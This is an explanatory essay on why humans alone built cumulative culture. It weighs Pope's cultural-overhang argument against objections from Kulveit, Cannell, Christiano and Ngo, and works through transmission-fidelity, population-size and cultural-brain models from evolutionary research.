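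Such cases suggest that human learning can tolerate large changes in the layout of the brain. They are weaker evidence about how humans came to differ from other apes. A person with one hemisphere still has human genes, human neurons and a human upbringing, and any special feature of human learning could be present in the remaining half.

Pope also has to explain why humans are so versatile if no new general faculty appeared. Yudkowsky said in the podcast interview that people are worse at programming than at throwing or running because evolution did not shape them for it. Pope replied that evolution had produced a general learning process, biased towards skills that were useful to our ancestors. When people meet something unfamiliar, they can read a book about it, ask somebody who knows, or run an experiment. Each of these gives the brain different material to learn from, and over many generations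 this process, which Pope notes we sometimes call science, has widened the range of material available.

He defended the same idea in the AXRP interview. He said that people need data from a field to become competent in it, and that no amount of reasoning skill would let someone build molecular machines without such data. Researchers who learned to edit genes with CRISPR did not also learn to build these machines. He added that if scientists in the 1600s could have gotten immediate feedback on every hypothesis, they might have quickly worked through most of science. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people have also found institutions and ways of thinking that help with science in general. Pope agreed that some learners use data better than others, but maintained that they all still need it.

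That concession brings Pope closer to the threshold view. A defender of that view can accept that nobody understands metallurgy without seeing what happens to heated rocks, and still hold that humans learn far more than chimpanzees would from the same observations. Pope's argument shows why data is necessary, but not how much of the human advantage comes from better data and how much from better use of it. His claim that no small change to the brain produced human versatility is therefore an inference, and he states it more firmly than the evidence allows.

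Pope's argument is easier to defend for the period since farming began than for the whole history of *Homo sapiens*. Only about 600 generations have passed since farming began, and evolution probably changed the brain little in that time. About 15,000 have passed since *Homo sapiens* appeared, which gave selection much more time to reorganise the brain without leaving a clear trace in the skull. If that happened, the first farmers may have been better individual learners than the first members of their species.

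The difficulty is clearer in a thought experiment from the discussion that followed the essay, in which every parent in some species can pass on everything it knows. Meerkats with all the knowledge of their ancestors might live much as they do now, only 30 per cent more successfully, because there is a limit to what a meerkat can discover or use. Each species would have its own limit. Pope's account works best if that limit rose smoothly through human evolution, or was already high long before culture began to grow quickly. If it rose abruptly, the decisive change would have been in the brain, and culture would have been how people approached the new limit. A smooth rise in brain size is compatible with either possibility.

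### Saturated and unsaturated channels

Critics soon objected that the essay was wrong to call genes other animals' only means of transmission, since those animals also pass on what they learn. Pope replied that what matters is whether the amount transmitted can keep growing. In other species, he said, the channels for passing on learned information already carry about as much as they can. A lion cub may learn to hunt by watching its mother. Once it hunts as well as she does, more watching adds little, and its own cubs will start from about the same place. Human parents can also describe a hunt that happened years ago or explain an idea that nobody has tried yet.

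A small model shows why the difference matters. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation. In one species, parents can also pass on up to 50 units of learned information, and they reach that limit straight away. In another, each generation passes on everything it inherited plus five new units.

| Generations | Genes only | Genes and a saturated channel | Genes and an unsaturated channel |
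|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 60,000 |

After ten generations, the two species with learned traditions have the same total, and an observer who looked only at how much their young learned from adults would have little reason to expect them to diverge. After 10,000 generations, the saturated channel still supplies only 50 units, or half a per cent of its species' total, while the unsaturated channel has supplied five-sixths of the other species' total. In Pope's terms, a saturated channel raises the height of the line on a graph, and an unsaturated one raises its slope. The five units per generation in this example are also far below his own estimate of 126,000 lasting updates per generation.

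The reply answers the objection that animal traditions alone should have led to civilisation, but it does not explain why a channel saturates. Forgetting could be one simple cause. If each generation adds five units of knowledge but loses a tenth of what it inherited, the stock grows until losses equal additions, at 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 units. If the loss falls to 1 per cent, the limit rises to 500, and at 0.1 per cent it is 5,000. In that case, animals and humans could have the same kind of channel and differ only in how much knowledge they lose. A gradual improvement in memory or teaching could then raise the limit greatly without any sudden change in the brain.

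Neither version produces the acceleration of recent history, because adding five units every generation gives a straight line. Growth can accelerate only if existing knowledge helps people find more, perhaps by feeding a larger population or giving it better tools. If the stock of knowledge grew by a net 0.1 per cent per generation, it would take about 14,000 years to double. People living through such growth would hardly notice it, which could help explain why *Homo sapiens* took so long to start farming. But at that rate the stock would still take 14,000 years to double today, so the growth rate must have risen since, and Pope's distinction between saturated and unsaturated channels does not explain why.

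### A necessary condition

When Pope described how culture released the brain's wasted learning, he wrote "I don't think there's anything else to explain here". Later, in discussion with his critics, he made the narrower claim that an overhang was necessary for the sudden rise in human capability but might not have been sufficient. He suggested that other conditions probably mattered too, such as surroundings that favoured progress, a way of learning that pays enough attention to other members of the species, and not living entirely in water. He also said he had not tried to determine why humans in particular transmit so much. His main purpose was to connect the speed of human progress with the gap between how fast brains learn and how fast genes change.

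The narrower claim is easier to defend, since an intelligent sea creature might have plenty of learning to pass on and still be unable to light a fire, but it explains less. By Pope's method of counting, an ape would make about 1.58 billion updates in a 25-year generation, more than the human in his example makes in 20 years. Chimpanzees would then have as large an overhang as humans, so what set humans apart must be whatever allowed them to use theirs.

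One of the conditions Pope mentions, a tendency to learn by attending closely to others, is a feature of the brain. If human ancestors acquired it through a fairly small genetic change, his account would resemble Hanson's, in which brains became good enough at copying and culture then produced most of the remaining gains in ability. If many species already had it, something outside the individual brain, such as group size or a long childhood, would have to explain why only humans built so much on what they copied.

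## The objection that culture is more than extra information passed on

Pope argues that culture transformed human history by passing on learning that used to be lost when the learner died. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts this explanation because many other species also pass on some of their learning, and none has built anything like a civilisation. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), a reply to Pope's essay, he describes Pope's version of evolutionary history as somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong".

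### A gain that other species should already have taken

Kulveit first objected in the comments on *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a copy of Pope's essay under another title. To show that animals pass on more than genes, he gave a list he had asked the language model GPT-4 to write. Young animals copy their parents, pick up microbes from their mothers, respond in the womb to their mothers' hormones and diet, and grow up in dams or nests that earlier generations built. They can also sometimes inherit chemical marks that change how active a gene is. The general point is sound. The biologists Russell Bonduriansky and Troy Day told the website Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, in *Extended Heredity*, that the evidence had always indicated that heredity involves more than genes.

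Kulveit argues that ways of passing on learning have evolved many times because they are so useful. If passing on more learning were enough to start explosive growth, every species that learns a lot from its parents should have gone through it. Only humans did, so something else must have happened to them.

Most of the routes on the list carry very little information, though. A chemical mark can turn a gene up or down but cannot pass on the location of a water hole. A dam shelters young beavers but doesn't necessarily help them learn to build one. Only copying and teaching pass on skills in any detail, so the objection depends mainly on them. Even with copying and teaching, natural selection can fail to produce an enormous long-run gain if the next small step towards it brings no benefit. For example, a slightly better teacher has no advantage when her young already know everything they can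 use.

Kulveit's own explanation is similar. He suggests that human ancestors used the available ways of passing on information as long as the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Then some other change made learning from others more valuable, and people evolved to pass on more. If so, better transmission was a result of the decisive change.

### Culture as a second evolutionary search

Kulveit is most interested in the moment when culture itself began to evolve. A practice such as soaking poisonous roots survives only if people copy it at least as fast as others forget it or die. Let R be the average number of new people who learn the practice from each person who has it. If 100 people know it and R is 0.9, fewer than one will know it after 50 rounds of copying. If R is 1.1, nearly 12,000 will know it, provided there are enough people to learn it. Once R rises above 1 for many practices, they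 can spread, vary and compete with one another, much as genes do.

In Pope's picture, individual brains do the learning and culture stores some of the results. Kulveit instead describes culture as a search that runs across many brains at once and continues after any one of them dies. Suppose a hundred families soak their roots in slightly different ways, and neighbours copy whichever families fall ill least often. After some generations, everyone may use an excellent method that nobody worked out and nobody can explain. Kulveit credits this kind of search with finding fire, symbolic communication, and specialisation and trade. Pope's calculation of lasting brain updates leaves out this selection among practices.

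Fire is a difficult example for Kulveit. Human ancestors used it long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. If cultural evolution discovered it, then cultural evolution's search was already running and stayed slow for most of its history, so the start of that search would not explain why technology sped up so much later.

Kulveit does not insist on this cause. His original comment lists several others that might have been fundamental:

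- People may have needed ever larger brains to outwit rivals who were also trying to outwit them. Understanding a fixed environment soon stops repaying the energy a bigger brain uses, but understanding other minds has no such limit.
- Life in large groups may have had the same effect without the scheming.
- People may have domesticated themselves by favouring the less aggressive, which let groups act together.

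He adds that the answer could be a combination of these, or something stranger.

### How the cause could have acted suddenly

Kulveit illustrates the possibility of a sudden start with an imaginary spell. Anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters, can cast the spell and raise their reproductive success by 50 per cent, but a single wrong bit makes it fail. Human ancestors might have gone a million years with more than enough memory to pass on the spell before anyone discovered it. If one person in 10,000 then discovered it and people taught it only to their own children, its users would outnumber everyone else after 23 generations, or about 460 years.

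Some real skills are a little like this. Someone who learns most of the steps for making fire by rubbing sticks together still gets no fire. But many other skills are useful even when only partly learned, since half a shelter still keeps off some of the wind.

Kulveit's other example is a telephone line. Copper wire can carry far more information than a voice call uses. Modems at each end turn data into signals suited to the wire, so much more gets through the same wire. Symbolic language could have done the same for brains that could already see, hear and remember well. It would also have helped in ways unrelated to inheritance, such as by letting hunters coordinate. Kulveit thinks that if somebody taught sign language to a group of wild apes, the knowledge might well persist and make them more successful, with no change to their genes.

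Engineers, however, designed the modem as a finished device. A few words are useful without grammar, and each further word or rule may help a little more, so a better code could also have developed gradually. Kulveit's examples show only that a sudden start was possible, and he offers them mainly to challenge Pope's confidence that there was nothing else to explain.

### Wolves and chihuahuas

Human children learn far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but Kulveit considers this very weak evidence that the ability to learn from others set off the human rise. He estimates that human genes have been evolving for some ten thousand generations in surroundings shaped by culture, and culture would have favoured children who learned well from others. The ability could therefore be a result of culture. Similarly, people bred chihuahuas to be loyal and harmless compared with wolves; their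 wild ancestors did not become chihuahuas because they had a store of unused loyalty. Someone who did not know that herding came before the ability to digest milk as an adult might also suppose that this ability led people to keep cattle.

The warning applies just as much to the threshold view, whose defenders often start from what living people can do and living chimpanzees cannot. It also applies to Kulveit's own candidate causes, since a mild temper or a talent for managing large groups might equally be a product of culture. Comparing living species can show how they differ today, but finding the cause requires evidence about which difference came first.

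### Pope's answer and the dispute over mirror neurons

Pope replied to Kulveit's post mostly by quoting two of their earlier exchanges. His main answer was that the other routes are already saturated. This answers the prediction that every species with learned traditions should have built a civilisation. It also corrects the essay's claim that animals lose everything they learn. Kulveit was right on that point, but the essay's argument still holds. Pope did not address the examples of the spell or the dogs in the quoted exchanges.

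Kulveit did not accept that animals' channels for passing on information are full. He thinks animals don't pass on more because it isn't worth it, or because their young cannot learn more. A commenter on Pope's essay similarly argued that a lion passes on its hunting technique by hunting, which it has to do anyway, but would have to behave oddly to pass on most other things. People can tell a story about fighting lions without going near one. If this is right, passing on information became much easier for humans, and a channel that looks full may instead be hard to use.

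Kulveit uses mirror neurons to argue that capacity was not the obstacle. These brain cells fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. He cites a finding that about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain are mirror neurons, and he takes them to be equipment for copying at a very high rate.

Recent recordings make that interpretation less secure. In *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails*, Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023) studied 177 mirror neurons in two rhesus macaques as the monkeys lifted, twisted or shifted an object and as they watched a person do the same. The researchers trained classifiers to identify the action from the neurons' activity. A classifier trained on the watching trials identified watched actions perfectly at the best moment, but one trained on the monkeys' own movements identified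 at most 50 to 60 per cent of them, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Most of the neurons therefore represented a seen action differently from a performed one. About 20 per cent used the same code for both, and only some of the time.

Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, found a similar mismatch in single cells between when macaques used four grips and when they watched them. Only 67 of 240 mirror neurons responded to the grips in a consistently similar order in both conditions. But the whole group's activity overlapped enough for a classifier trained on one condition to recognise grips in the other, from about the middle of the movement. So monkeys' brains hold detailed information about movements they see, some of it in a form that also fits their own movements.

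Kulveit recommends roughly estimating how much information this channel could carry, and the results of Pomper and colleagues make that possible. Correctly identifying one of three equally likely actions conveys log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. At 55 per cent accuracy, with the errors split evenly between the other two actions, the figure drops to about 0.14 bits. At that rate, about 900 demonstrations could convey 128 bits, and a larger set of actions or more neurons would convey more. The channel could therefore probably carry a short but valuable piece of culture. The estimate doesn't account for whether the monkey remembers the action it saw or ever performs it.

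Monkeys seldom seem to learn by imitating one another. Gross (2006), in *Evolution of Neonatal Imitation*, reported the general belief that they do not imitate to learn as great apes do, even though rhesus monkeys have mirror neurons. Newborn macaques copy some facial gestures, but according to *Neonatal Imitation in Rhesus Macaques* they stop within about a week. Voelkl and Huber (2007), however, in *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*, let marmosets watch another marmoset open a plastic box in an unusual way, and in a statistical test 13 of the watchers' 14 movements were indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread of Alternative Foraging Techniques*, a study of vervet monkeys, suggests that researchers too quickly dismissed a role for mirror neurons in such learning.

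Mirror neurons also may not have evolved for copying. According to BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks they form after birth, when an animal repeatedly sees an action while performing it. This happens when a parent imitates a child, so some human mirror neurons may come from social life. Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, conclude that the brain areas containing them help to distinguish actions such as types of grip but not to work out what somebody intends, so an apprentice might copy every movement of a toolmaker's hands without knowing which ones matter.

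Kulveit could reply that if capacity was never the problem, he would expect monkeys to have mirror neurons but imitate little. The same facts fit the opposite conclusion, that mirror neurons are not much of a channel on their own. The recordings slightly favour the second reading, because the activity would need a good deal of translation before it could guide the monkey's own hands. They do not show that other species' channels are full, so Pope's position remains unproven too.

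### Cannell's claim about language

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thought Kulveit had missed the main point. Cannell argues that for civilisation to begin, a population must pass on enough new knowledge to outweigh what it loses through deaths, and that only symbolic language makes this possible. In his view, the other routes carry no significant general knowledge of the world, so adding them up makes no difference.

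In Cannell's view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with no special design, and a human raised by animals would be just a smart animal. Most of any brain's learning goes into controlling a body in a difficult world, and early language had to develop from the small amount left over. Language then let people learn from the experience of many others over many generations, while an animal has only about one lifetime of experience to learn from. Cannell compares this change to the step from single-celled to multicellular life, and expects it to happen only once.

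The distinction between general knowledge and skill is useful. A mother can show her child how to crack a nut, but she cannot convey by demonstration where the family found water in a drought forty years ago. Still, the claim that nothing short of language could outweigh the losses is stronger than this example supports. Some toolmaking traditions may have built up through watching and practice, and nobody knows how much language early toolmakers had.

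Kulveit answered that Cannell's claim was probably not literally true, but that if it were, it would prove Kulveit's own point. A symbolic language is a code, and a population might acquire a code quite abruptly without any increase in its capacity to send information. This answer counts against Pope's description of culture as more and better data, but less so against Cannell, who also expects an abrupt change. Kulveit and Cannell disagree mostly about whether an explanation should start from the loss of knowledge at death, and neither established when language appeared or how quickly.

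### More data, a better code or a new process

The accounts differ over what changed first, and they lead to different expectations:

| What changed | What researchers should find if it came first |
|---|---|
| More data: people kept more of what others had learned | Memory, teaching or childhood improved before technology did, and technology then grew roughly in step with them |
| A better code: symbols let the same brains share more | With equal time and practice, people who may speak preserve much more than people who may only demonstrate, above all about things that are out of sight |
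| A new process: practices began to spread and compete | Useful methods improved without anyone understanding them, and some practices spread even though they did their users no good |

Experiments with living people can test the last two expectations, but they cannot establish what happened in the past. If speech helps modern volunteers preserve a skill, that may be because their brains have evolved alongside speech. Practices that spread without helping anyone would show that culture can evolve independently, but not that this is how humans began to become so capable. The three changes could also have driven one another, since a better code would raise R, and a practice that spreads widely gives the next generation more to learn.

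Evidence about the order of events would be more informative. It would support Pope's account if the genes and bodily traits that help people learn from others spread before traditions became complex. If complex traditions came first, better transmission would look more like the chihuahua's loyalty. Ancient DNA and skeletons may eventually date some of the biological changes, and stone tools preserve evidence of some of the traditions. The possibility of a better code is the hardest to test, because speech leaves no such direct trace.

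## Why other species did not build up culture in the same way

Chimpanzees learn throughout their lives and pick up some habits from one another, so on Pope's account they already had much of what cultural accumulation requires. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano suggested that they accumulated so little because natural selection favoured chimpanzees that found food, avoided leopards and won mates. It favoured making technology, doing science or building up culture only when these helped with those other tasks. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore have been available for a long time without spreading.

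### What selection rewarded

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the changing selection pressures argument in 2020, according to the wiki entry of that name. It relies on two limits of natural selection. Selection does not favour a skill just because an animal's distant descendants will need it. It also acts mainly on individuals, and Christiano thinks an individual barely benefits from passing knowledge to the next generation, however much the group gains. When an animal or its surroundings change, selection may start to favour an ability that made no difference before, and that ability can then improve quickly. Christiano concludes that the jump in human abilities is weak evidence about AI, because AI developers select for usefulness throughout development.

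The point about individuals applies better to teaching than to learning. A chimpanzee that shows a stranger how to crack nuts helps the stranger but loses feeding time and gains almost nothing. A mother who teaches her infant does gain, because the infant carries her genes. So selection should favour good learners, and some teaching within families, wherever the group knows something worth learning. Christiano still has to explain why these smaller benefits did not add up to something larger in other species.

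In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo looks for that reason. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as reading emotions. What they seriously lack are cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. No other animal seems to have even a rudimentary language, including parrots, which can form words. Ngo gives three possible explanations, with a rough probability that each is the most important:

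- **Not useful (40 per cent).** Advanced cultural skills may bring little benefit to animals whose other abilities are well below human level. An animal that copies badly, or lives in a small group, has less to gain from them.
- **Not selected for (45 per cent).** Culture needs more than one party. A speaker is no use without a listener, speakers may lie, and listeners may never return the favour. These problems weaken selection on individuals even if the species would benefit.
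- **Too complex (15 per cent).** Infants' ability to acquire language seems very sophisticated. If it depended on earlier selection for general skills, it may have been very hard for chimpanzees to evolve.

These estimates are too rough for the difference between 40 and 45 per cent to matter. Ngo has doubts about the explanation he ranks highest, since many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar problems, often starting among relatives. He kept its probability high because he could imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

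Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that simple changes of this kind obviously exist and asked, "How else did humans evolve?" He also objected to calling this an evolutionary oversight. Someone who studies physics for years may then learn abstract algebra unusually fast. A graph of their skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because they had been trying to learn something else. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, and culture came later.

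Ngo replied that he was asking a slightly different question, about what would happen if a breeder selected monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect smoother progress than in the human case, because the breeder would reward every small step. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the human one, because the small steps might not do much. He defined a simple change as one that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could produce.

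Shah then asked whether a particular monkey with a mutation for a little early culture would have more children. This is the most useful question in the exchange because it has a definite answer in any given group, which depends on what the other monkeys know.

### The start-up problem

Learning from others brings little benefit until they know something worth learning, and a population builds up much knowledge only through such learning. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls this the start-up problem in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had described it in 1996 as a valley in fitness. A species must pass through a stage in which the disadvantages of being able to copy outweigh the benefits, and selection normally prevents it from doing so. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) explains that the valley is deeper where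 social learning is rarer.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose that cracking nuts raises an animal's reproduction by 20 per cent, and that a mutation lets a young animal copy the skill 80 per cent of the time after watching one adult, but requires extra brain tissue that lowers its reproduction by 1 per cent. If one adult in a hundred can crack nuts, the average gain is 0.01 × 0.8 × 20, or 0.16 per cent, which is less than the loss, so the mutation dies out. If half the adults can do it, the gain is 8 per cent and the mutation spreads. The gain equals the loss when about 6 per cent of adults have the skill. But a skill that common without copying is probably fairly easy to invent, so the young animal might have discovered it alone.

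Many animals do learn from others in cruder ways, for instance by going where others are feeding and then working out for themselves what to do. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) describes a mathematical model that may explain why they don't copy more accurately. In the model, low-fidelity copying evolves when learning alone is demanding and infrequent, and it is more stable when traits are simple and problems are easy. The conditions for accurate copying are stricter. An animal with simple problems can do well with a rough idea of what its neighbours are doing, and gains little from copying them exactly.

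Henrich suggests that human ancestors started building up culture because several circumstances coincided when they came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands and made it easier to find tools that others had dropped. Predators forced them into larger groups, which contained more inventions to copy. Stable couples then gave children more recognised relatives to learn from and more adults to feed them during a long childhood. Henrich admits that this is speculative, but it fits Shah's question well because each step would have benefited individuals immediately and made copying more worthwhile for the next generation.

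The valley may also be shallower than it looks. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses an experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen in which people improved on their predecessors' work after seeing only the finished products. A simple form of cumulative culture could therefore have existed before people evolved any special talent for teaching, and could have made that talent useful. However, the volunteers were modern humans, who may learn far more from a finished object than an early hominin could.

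### How long a copied skill lasts

Once there is something to learn, its survival depends on transmission fidelity, the probability *f* that a learner copies a skill accurately enough to pass it on. Suppose each person who has a skill teaches one other. The chance that the skill reaches the second learner is *f*², the third *f*³, and so on. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people who ever hold it is:

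1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1/(1 − *f*)

The formula gives 10 people at a fidelity of 0.90, 20 at 0.95, and 100 at 0.99. Ngo uses the step from 90 to 95 per cent to argue that culture becomes abruptly more useful as other abilities reduce copying errors. The formula supports this less than he suggests, because the number rises smoothly, even though it rises steeply near perfect copying, and every chain still ends unless copying is perfect.

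Magnus Enquist and colleagues showed in *One cultural parent makes no culture* (2010) that a real threshold appears when learners can copy from more than one person. If each learner copies only one person, the share of people with a skill is multiplied by *f*, the fidelity of copying, every generation. At a fidelity of 0.95, a skill that everybody once had would survive in only 8 per cent of people after 50 generations, unless someone reinvented it. If each learner can copy *n* people, with a separate chance of learning from each, the skill can persist when *n* × *f* is greater than 1. This product is the R in Kulveit's argument about how practices spread.

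The share *p* of people who hold the skill settles where *p* = 1 − (1 − *fp*)ⁿ. Solving this for two and three models gives:

| Fidelity | Lasting share, two models | Lasting share, three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.36 | 0% | 21% |
| 0.48 | 0% | 72% |
| 0.52 | 15% | 80% |
| 0.70 | 82% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 99% | nearly 100% |

At a copying fidelity of 0.48, a skill dies out when each learner has two people to copy, but most of the population keeps it when each has three. A young ape that can watch only its mother could therefore be an excellent learner and still belong to a species that steadily loses skills. For such a species, tolerance of strangers or a slightly larger group might matter more than any improvement in the brain.

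A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* pointed out that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Each skill may have its own abrupt threshold without any abrupt change in the number of skills a species can keep. A simple extension of the table's model supports this. If a learner gets each step of a skill right 90 per cent of the time and has two individuals to copy from, skills of up to 6 steps can persist. At 95 per cent the limit is 13 steps, and at 99 per cent it is 68. The limit rises at an increasing rate, but without a jump. Copying errors could therefore limit how much knowledge an animal can pass on, just as forgetting could.

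Ngo agreed that this was a good point but thought fidelity would matter more where some skills are prerequisites for others. A population that loses the use of fire also loses cooking and fire-hardened spears, as well as the chance to develop metalworking much later.

### Gains and losses in a whole culture

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how the build-up of culture depends on accurate copying. Their simulated population could invent up to ten basic traits and started with two. At each step, it invented a basic trait, combined two traits it had, modified one, or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland varied the chances of these four events and ran each version ten times for 5,000 steps. They used the rate of loss to stand for fidelity, since a population loses traits less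 often when it copies them accurately.

Cumulative culture developed only when losses made up no more than half of all events. Reducing the loss rate from 0.5 to 0.4 greatly increased the number, complexity and usefulness of traits. The loss rate alone accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30 per cent for the rate of combination and about 10 per cent for the rate of modification. The rate of new invention had no significant effect.

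The threshold is where it is because nearly every event other than a loss adds a trait, so a culture grows if fewer than half of the events are losses and shrinks if more are. At a loss rate of 0.4, gains outnumber losses by about 1,000 over a full run. Because a low loss rate also meant more creativity in this design, Lewis and Laland ran further simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss was still the most important. The low value of invention also results partly from an assumption that nobody in the simulation can invent a complicated, highly useful trait from scratch. Lewis and Laland justify this by noting that historians of technology find few such inventions.

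Combining traits lets a culture grow faster as it gets larger, which Pope's saturated and unsaturated channels leave out. Ten traits make 45 possible pairs, while a hundred make 4,950. When Lewis and Laland let events happen more often in larger cultures, the number of traits rose exponentially if combination and modification were common, but levelled off if most new traits were basic inventions, even with the same loss rate. Preventing loss is therefore necessary but not sufficient for rapid growth in this model.

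Real animals are harder to place on these curves. Lewis and Laland noted in 2012 that nobody had measured typical fidelity in different species or for different ways of learning. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* cites research suggesting that other animals innovate too, whereas faithful transmission of complex skills seems rare outside humans.

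Skills can also be passed on faithfully without exact imitation. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that precise copying works in a static world but may fail when conditions vary. An ape that exactly repeats its mother's hammer blow will miss if its nut is smaller, but one that knows the aim and keeps adjusting its blows will probably end up with the same skill. If so, some of what modelers call fidelity comes from the learner's own problem-solving ability.

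### The number of people who can learn from one another

Henrich proposed a model in 2004 in which population size determines whether a skill improves. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and in a large population somebody may do better by luck or insight. That person becomes the model for the next generation. The average change in skill per generation is:

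change = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *a* measures how much a typical copy falls short, *b* how widely copies vary, and *N* the number of learners. The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the assumed shape of the variation. A difficult skill has a high *a* relative to *b*. The change is zero, and the skill merely holds steady, when *N* = e^(*a/b* − 0.577). The table gives the change in units of *b* for two levels of difficulty:

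| Learners | Change when *a/b* = 7 | Change when *a/b* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| Critical population | about 616 | about 4,550 |

A population of 1,000 would improve the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, although the same people practise both. Raising *a/b* by 2 multiplies the critical population by about 7.4. Lowering *a/b* shrinks it just as sharply, so a modest improvement in copying could let a much smaller group sustain the same skill.

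Living primate species have average group sizes of 1 to about 70, according to Muthukrishna and colleagues. With 70 learners, a skill improves only if *a/b* is below about 4.8. Group size alone could therefore keep ape culture simple, even if apes were good at copying. Early human groups were probably small too, so contact between groups would have mattered as much as group size.

The model assumes that everyone can identify the best performer and get close enough to learn from them. Where people copy only their relatives, the effective number of learners is far smaller than the population. Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for a prehistoric skill, and archaeologists dispute Henrich's application of the model to Tasmania. Experiments with living people give the general idea some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that cumulative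 improvement is more likely in larger or partially connected groups, and with teaching or language.

### Brains and culture growing together

The models so far keep learners' brains fixed, but Muthukrishna and colleagues let brains evolve as well. Their Cultural Brain Hypothesis holds that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. When a group has more knowledge, the benefits of a larger brain are more likely to outweigh its drawbacks, and larger brains let the group hold more knowledge. The researchers use a simulation to test when this form of gene-culture coevolution leads to rapid growth in both.

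It begins with 50 groups of 10 animals that have very small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to copy. Each generation goes through the same stages:

1. Young animals inherit their parent's brain size and tendency to copy, with occasional mutations. Better-informed adults may have more young, and groups with more knowledge can support more members.
2. Each youngster learns either alone or from its parent. It can never know more than its brain can hold.
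3. It may then learn again, alone or from another adult in its group. A species that often learns from other adults at this stage would need a long childhood.
4. One animal in ten moves to another group.
5. Some animals die before they can reproduce. The risk rises with the square of brain size and falls with knowledge. An animal that knows nothing has a 1 per cent risk with a brain of 10 units, a 25 per cent risk with 50 units, and no chance of surviving with 100.

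The researchers ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years, which is about the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. They counted a culture as cumulative if an average member, learning alone, had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the group's typical level of knowledge.

Few simulated species evolved cumulative culture. It required a fidelity of nearly 100 per cent when all animals began as individual learners, which is the more realistic starting point. If they all began as social learners instead, it evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed about 85 per cent. This difference is the start-up problem, and it may be exaggerated because Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately gave social learning a disadvantage in the second round of learning. Even in the runs that began with social learners, individual learners took over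 at first because there was nothing yet to copy.

Three other conditions helped. The ancestors had to be only moderately good at learning alone, because poor individual learners produce little worth copying and very good ones have little need to copy. Their surroundings had to reward knowledge enough to sustain a large brain. Successful animals also had to have only slightly more young than others. If the best-informed few produced most of the next generation, brains grew quickly through individual learning, but the population lost the variety it needed to switch to copying and often died out.

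The simulation offers a possible reason why only one lineage took off. Several fairly ordinary conditions had to hold at once, and the most important was hard to meet at the outset. But copying fidelity is fixed within each run, so the simulation can show that a species with nearly perfect copying would take off, but not how a species came to copy so well. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that fidelity would have risen by genetic or cultural evolution if they had let it vary, and they leave this to later work.

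They also compared their simulated species with real primates. Among simulated species that mostly learned socially, brain size correlated with group size at 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. Brain size correlated with the amount of social learning at 0.72 in the simulation and 0.69 in real primates, although the real figure falls to 0.36 after correcting for similarity between related species. The match for childhood is poor. Brain size correlated with the length of the learning period at only 0.17 in the simulation, while the real correlation, which uses a somewhat different measure of childhood, is 0.61. The agreement is only modest support for the model, because other explanations for large brains, such as the demands of social life in big groups, predict some of the same correlations.

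### When copying replaces thinking

Culture does not necessarily make individuals cleverer. Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, points to a paradox in the idea that social learning encourages general intelligence, since researchers often suggest that social learning reduces an animal's need to explore and think for itself. A youngster that can copy a good way of opening nuts has less need to invent one.

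In the simulation, average brain size fell when copiers first spread through a population of individual learners, because they could take knowledge from others without needing the brains that had produced it. Once copiers were the majority, brains began to grow again to hold the increasing stock of knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that a process similar to the early decline may help explain why human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 to 20,000 years. This is speculative, since people had already depended on culture for a very long time by then, and their bodies shrank over the same period.

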